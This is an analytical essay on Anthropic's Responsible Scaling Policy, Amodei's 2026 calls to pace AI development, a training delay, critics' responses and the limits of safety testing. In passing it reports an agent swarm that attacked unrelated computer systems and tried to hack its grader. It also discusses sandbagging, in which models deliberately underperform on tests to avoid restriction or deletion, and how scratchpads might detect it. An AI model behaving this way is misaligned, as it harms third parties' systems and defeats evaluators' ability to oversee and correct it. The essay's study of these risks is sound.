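In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted the United States to regulate AI models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents.

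Amodei mentioned the Responsible Scaling Policy only in a footnote, as a warning to legislators. He wrote that when Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of rules, it repeatedly found that requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. This agrees with Karnofsky's complaint about commitments that are hard to change. It is also an objection to detailed versions of the rules Amodei was asking for, since a law is harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

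In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress. He said that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

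He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argued, researchers had plenty to study, and an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: giving outside evaluators in each company the same access as employees, getting companies in democracies to agree on limits with government support, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

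OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In June, Anthropic had said that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, and a blogger had similarly complained in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that it is convenient for a company if its competitors stop while its own revenue keeps coming in. Karnofsky had argued the opposite, that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw. A leader does give up more by slowing down, unless the agreed limits preserve its lead.

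In its October Roadmap, Anthropic then promised a policy framework on the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and again before selling it. The government could block training and internal use, whereas in June Amodei had asked only that it have power over releases. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The law would also bar companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the central rule of version 1.0, except that the government would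 enforce it on everyone.

He still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thought the benefits were great, and he believed companies could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### The training delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had recently decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security, and it wanted time to improve both, especially the protection of the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, and that it would also try waiting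 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous abilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the median delay at only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. This is shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run waits. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait from then on, it would delay the full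 automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious about a deal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he objected to Anthropic's strategy of competing for the lead in order to set an example. He argued that this draws other companies into the races for both safety and superintelligence, and he considered even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*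 (2026), Roger Dearnaley gave the company more credit because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

The delay does not contradict the 2026 policy. Karnofsky had objected to promising a pause in advance, and Anthropic had added in April that it might pause even when none of its commitments required it. But the company was now voluntarily doing much of what version 1.0 had required, while competitors carried on. It was even prioritizing the protection of weights, though Karnofsky had doubted that this was the best use of the security effort.

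Anthropic also did not look deluded, at least to investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose on the news, 11 days after it became a public company. Karnofsky had predicted a bad reception in the political climate of February, before the incidents that alarmed Amodei, so the climate may have changed more than the argument. The case against pausing alone was mainly about a halt that might last for years, and a six-week delay with research continuing is too short to show whether Anthropic could survive one.

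## Whether the tests and the company can be relied on

A company can pause over a dangerous model only if it notices the danger. When Wiblin asked what was most likely to make the policy fall short, Joseph answered that Anthropic might test a model and fail to detect that it is dangerous.

### What the tests can miss

Joseph's biggest reservation about Anthropic's policy was that the tests might fail to elicit everything a model can do. He told 80,000 Hours that a better researcher might get the same model to succeed, citing the saying "No negative result is final." Outsiders could do little to help, since the strongest forms of elicitation involve retraining the model.

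For the autonomy tests, Joseph thought a threshold of 50% success was fairly conservative, because a model would need to be far more reliable to spread across the internet while people tried to stop it. But he said developers may be able to build on a model that succeeds 10% of the time, by rewarding its successes in further training. Getting from 10% to 70% is often easier than getting from zero to 10%. A model with a low score might therefore be close to achieving a high score, and testers would have to do the extra training to find out.

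Joseph's other reservation was that Anthropic tests only for dangers it has thought of. It might have missed one entirely, or expected it to appear at a later level than it does. He encouraged outsiders to describe new dangers and publish tests for them, because busy companies could easily run a test that someone else had prepared. In version 2.0, Anthropic also required its staff to make a compelling case that the dangers they had not tested for posed no substantial risk. This requirement might catch carelessness, but staff cannot make a very strong case about dangers that nobody has imagined.

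Known dangers can also arrive in an unexpected order. Joseph had given a very large cyberattack as an example of a red line, but in version 2.0 Anthropic set no threshold for hacking and promised only to keep studying it. By September 2026, hacking by AI agents was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting slower progress.

A model might also do badly on the tests on purpose to avoid restrictions or deletion, which researchers call sandbagging. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try to deceive their testers before they were good at it, so that Anthropic would catch them and know to stop. He admitted that this might fail if models gained abilities suddenly. Wiblin suggested rewarding a model for any sign of willingness until it showed everything it could do. Joseph was confident that this would undo a model's training to refuse requests, but he was not confident that it would expose a model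 tricking its testers.

Joseph also said researchers can give a model a scratchpad, where it writes notes that the system grading its answers does not see, and then read those notes. They might also use interpretability to find the mechanism that makes a model fail on purpose. As of 2024, they had tried scratchpads only on models too weak to be catastrophically dangerous, and he said they would want much more robust tools for stronger ones.

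Amodei was at least as frank about the limits of testing. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. He hoped that monitoring one model would give early signs of how people might misuse the next. Such monitoring seems reasonable for abilities that grow gradually, but it offers little protection against a sudden jump in ability or the theft of a model before its release.

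### The size of the buffer

Anthropic meant the safety buffer to absorb some of these errors. Under version 1.0 it was supposed to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, with a buffer of a factor of six. Suppose a model is just short of the yellow line at one test and crosses it immediately afterwards. If we call its effective compute at that point 1, the next compute-based test comes at 4 and the red line is at about 6. When that test comes back positive, the model is only a factor of about 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the red line.

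How long that margin lasts depends on the training run. If the number of chips and the methods stay the same, a run that takes 60 days to reach the second test will reach the red line 30 days later. This is the worst case, because a model that crosses the yellow line just before a test still has nearly the whole buffer left, and one of the extra tests every three months might catch the crossing sooner. But the 30-day figure assumes that testers bring out the model's full abilities. If they underestimate the model by the improvement that a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute would bring, no margin is left.

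Mowshowitz thought the buffer was too small, according to Wiblin. If a model improved suddenly, or testers had underrated it, Anthropic might find it had already trained something quite dangerous. It would then have to decide whether to delete a model that had been very expensive to train. But Wiblin noted that with a larger buffer, staff would keep testing models they were confident were harmless and might come to resent the policy.

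Joseph called the size of the gap a judgement call and thought it was reasonable. He could not give figures, because the differences between Anthropic's models were confidential, but he said the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was bigger than the gap the policy allowed. This is only partly reassuring, because it means Anthropic had to test more than once per generation, but also that a single new generation could use up the whole gap if the tests during training failed.

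He also warned against treating the numbers as precise, because nobody really knew how much effective compute separated the yellow lines from the red ones. The clearest evidence that the buffer was too small would be a model that went from below the yellow line to past the red line between one test and the next. Joseph said this would be the failure the buffer was meant to prevent rather than a warning of it, though a smaller overshoot might come first.

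### Risk as a percentage

Wiblin relayed a critic's suggestion that Anthropic should put numbers on its risks, as engineers do for aircraft. The company could state the yearly chance that its model weights will be stolen, and the highest chance it would accept, instead of calling theft "unlikely".

Joseph liked numerical estimates in principle, because "it probably won't happen" could mean anything from 0 to 50%. But he thought most people assume that a percentage comes from a calculation. Anthropic had no large record of governments trying to steal its weights, so its percentages would rest on the judgement of its security experts. He recommended that colleagues use such estimates among themselves, but worried that the company could not answer outsiders who asked how it knew.

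Wiblin replied that governments might hear "very unlikely" and assume there was no danger, while Anthropic privately put the chance of theft at 1 to 3% a year. He conceded that a dishonest company could claim to be below any limit. But his point holds for an honest company. If a rough estimate helps its staff decide what risk is acceptable, it would also help the people who bear that risk, as long as the company explains how rough the estimate is.

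### A policy that the company can rewrite

When Wiblin asked on Twitter for people's biggest reservations, probably the most common was that the policy is not legally binding, so Anthropic could drop it when it mattered. Much of the wording was also open to interpretation, since someone had to decide what counted as "unlikely" or "substantial".

Joseph accepted that the policy relied heavily on good faith, but thought it would be hard to break. The board had approved it, so nobody could drop it on a whim. He said he would refuse an order to train a model and ignore the policy, and that his team would refuse if he passed it on. One team checked that the tests and red-teaming had been done properly. He also wanted whistleblower-type protections for staff who thought the company was breaking its rules or not trying hard enough to elicit models' capabilities. In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic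 promised staff a way to report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Wiblin was not reassured, because OpenAI had also presented its board as a safeguard. When that board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff and investors rebelled and he returned within days. Joseph replied that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had real power to elect members of Anthropic's board, and would eventually elect most of them, but he agreed that culture mattered more in the end. The OpenAI case complicates that answer, because its staff were united and used their influence against the board.

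All of these checks are better at stopping someone from breaking the policy than at stopping the leadership from changing it. Joseph expected changes mainly where a test had turned out to be a poor measure of danger, and he could not picture anyone getting an exemption because "there's a bunch of money on the table". In 2026 Anthropic replaced a rule, so nobody had to ask Joseph's team to ignore it. The revision was neither a correction to a poor test nor an exemption. The process was slow, though, and Karnofsky rejected the idea that the company could revise the policy whenever it liked.

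Joseph said he would feel more comfortable if outside auditors made the important judgements, as accountants do for company finances. But in 2024 there was no established profession of AI auditors, and an auditor without enough expertise might miss what a model could do. Two years later, Karnofsky still listed obstacles to outside review in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. He also thought government agencies would be reluctant to comment publicly on a single company. By February 2026, Anthropic had tried outside review on only one of its four categories of risk. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve the reviewers the company chose, which addresses some of the worry about independence.

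### The escape clause

An exception in version 1.0 gave Anthropic some room to lower its safeguards without revising the policy. Wiblin asked whether it would let the company abandon the policy as soon as a careless competitor pulled ahead. Joseph said it was a last resort, not a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for a company falling behind commercially. He said nobody knew what a race to build AGI would look like, and he thought the stakes might be high enough to justify going ahead.

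METR had recommended something similar in 2023. Karnofsky quotes its advice that a developer should first try everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. If it still went ahead, it should tell its staff, board and government plainly that its scaling was no longer safe.

Version 2 broadened the exception. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. The clause's rationale was that Anthropic would then add only a little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

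A competitor's carelessness is a much more ordinary event than the global emergency in version 1.0, so Wiblin's reading fits the later clause better than Joseph's does. Anthropic's reasoning had also changed. In a footnote to version 1.0, it refused to count other companies' models in the baseline when judging how much risk its own added, and said that dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Under version 2, the danger posed by a rival could be a reason for Anthropic to do less.

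Anthropic never announced that it was using the clause. Version 3.0 made the clause largely unnecessary, because the company no longer has to wait for a rival to cross a threshold first.

### Security that nobody knew how to build

Wiblin's most accurate prediction was about computer security. Anthropic had suggested that ASL-4 or ASL-5 would require protection against state-backed hackers, while admitting that nobody yet knew how to provide it. Wiblin doubted that one company could solve a problem that nobody else had solved in decades. If governments did not help, he expected Anthropic to have to choose between a very long pause and a weaker policy. He thought people could give in to the pressure to weaken the policy, even if they did so "kicking and screaming".

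Joseph said Anthropic should pause and put all its efforts into safety and security, with outside experts if necessary. If that failed, it should make a public case to governments and other companies that the danger was imminent. He did not expect the policy to require zero risk, and thought extreme measures, such as letting only one person use a model, might sometimes be enough. He also argued that people do not have to follow incentives, and pointed out that Wiblin could probably earn more doing something other than podcasting.

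Wiblin asked what would happen if months or years passed and nobody else stopped. Joseph accepted that Anthropic might fail as a business, just as it might if it made worse models.

Five months later, in version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. It expected to require protection against states for models that could automate AI research. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told staff that this was unrealistic and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He recalls that they dismissed him and told him to defer to the company's head of security, Jason Clinton.

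In February 2026, Karnofsky also said he thought the goal could not be reached without a long pause. He cited a paper in which RAND, a research institute, found that the highest level of security was not currently possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Wiblin was therefore right that the promise would not last, and largely right about why. But he imagined a company that had a dangerous model and reluctantly gave up the promise after a long wait. Anthropic instead changed the policy before it thought any of its models posed a high risk, and Karnofsky was enthusiastic about the change.

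Joseph's forecast is harder to judge, because Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause before the conditions for a pause arose. The company did argue publicly for regulation in 2026, as he said it should, and the training delay in November was partly for security. But he had accepted that Anthropic might lose the business if it paused, and Karnofsky did not think the company should accept that loss in the circumstances of early 2026.

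### The charge of broken promises

Hardly anyone argues that Anthropic should have paused in 2026 just because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. But he complained that people had relied on it, and he thought the company should be accountable for breaking its word.

He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The subject kept coming up because he believed Anthropic had broken an earlier, informal promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Staff denied this and told him that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

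His main public example dates from 2023, when a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. He had been involved in drafting the policy, as he disclosed in *RSPs are pauses done right*, so readers had good reason to take his word. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

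After the revision, Hubinger replied that his comment had been about what the policy required, not about whether Anthropic might change it. He also said that his case for such policies had always depended on governments making them law. That now looked extremely unlikely, he said, so people should have less faith in the approach. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a user it has committed never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison is fair, because the 2023 critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and correctly describing the current rules answers that question only if the rules last.

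Karnofsky accepted part of the charge, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he asked who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of it. He had mostly seen people repeat Hubinger's comment, though he had been at the company for only about a year. He also said that his own writing had always relied on regulation and mentioned escape clauses, and Habryka agreed that he had been consistent.

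Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the change as an attempt to find the firm commitments that would do the most good now that the prospects for policy and coordination had worsened. Mowshowitz quotes him admitting that Anthropic had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Habryka objected that a commitment is not firm if the company is still trying out different ones. Bowman's explanation may justify the new policy, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to rely on the old one.

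From the start, Anthropic said that it would update the policy and might correct existing levels and safeguards as well as add new ones, so anyone who read the policy as a permanent promise read too much into it. But the policy's own text, and not only loose talk by staff, gave the impression of a firm promise. Version 1.0 put a commitment to pause in bold type, and as late as version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. People could reasonably expect Anthropic to revise the tests and safeguards while assuming that it would keep this central promise.

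Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from that assumption because it made working for or supporting Anthropic easier to defend. Habryka's account of private conversations is one person's recollection, and neither he nor Mowshowitz shows how many people joined or supported the company because of the promise. Still, the public record shows that Anthropic encouraged a stronger expectation than it was prepared to meet.

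In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's commitments "have held up pretty well", and compared its record favourably with those of other companies. The scaling policy had not yet required ASL-3 safeguards, so its most demanding promises were untested. Karnofsky says he had started pushing to replace the policy in February.

Joseph had told 80,000 Hours that people should stop trusting Anthropic if it changed the policy in a way that everyone thought was silly and that really added risk. Version 3.0 does not clearly fail that test, since even some of its harshest critics thought the old promise had to be dropped. But the test covers only whether a change is sensible, so a company could pass it every time and still leave people unable to rely on what it says it will do next.
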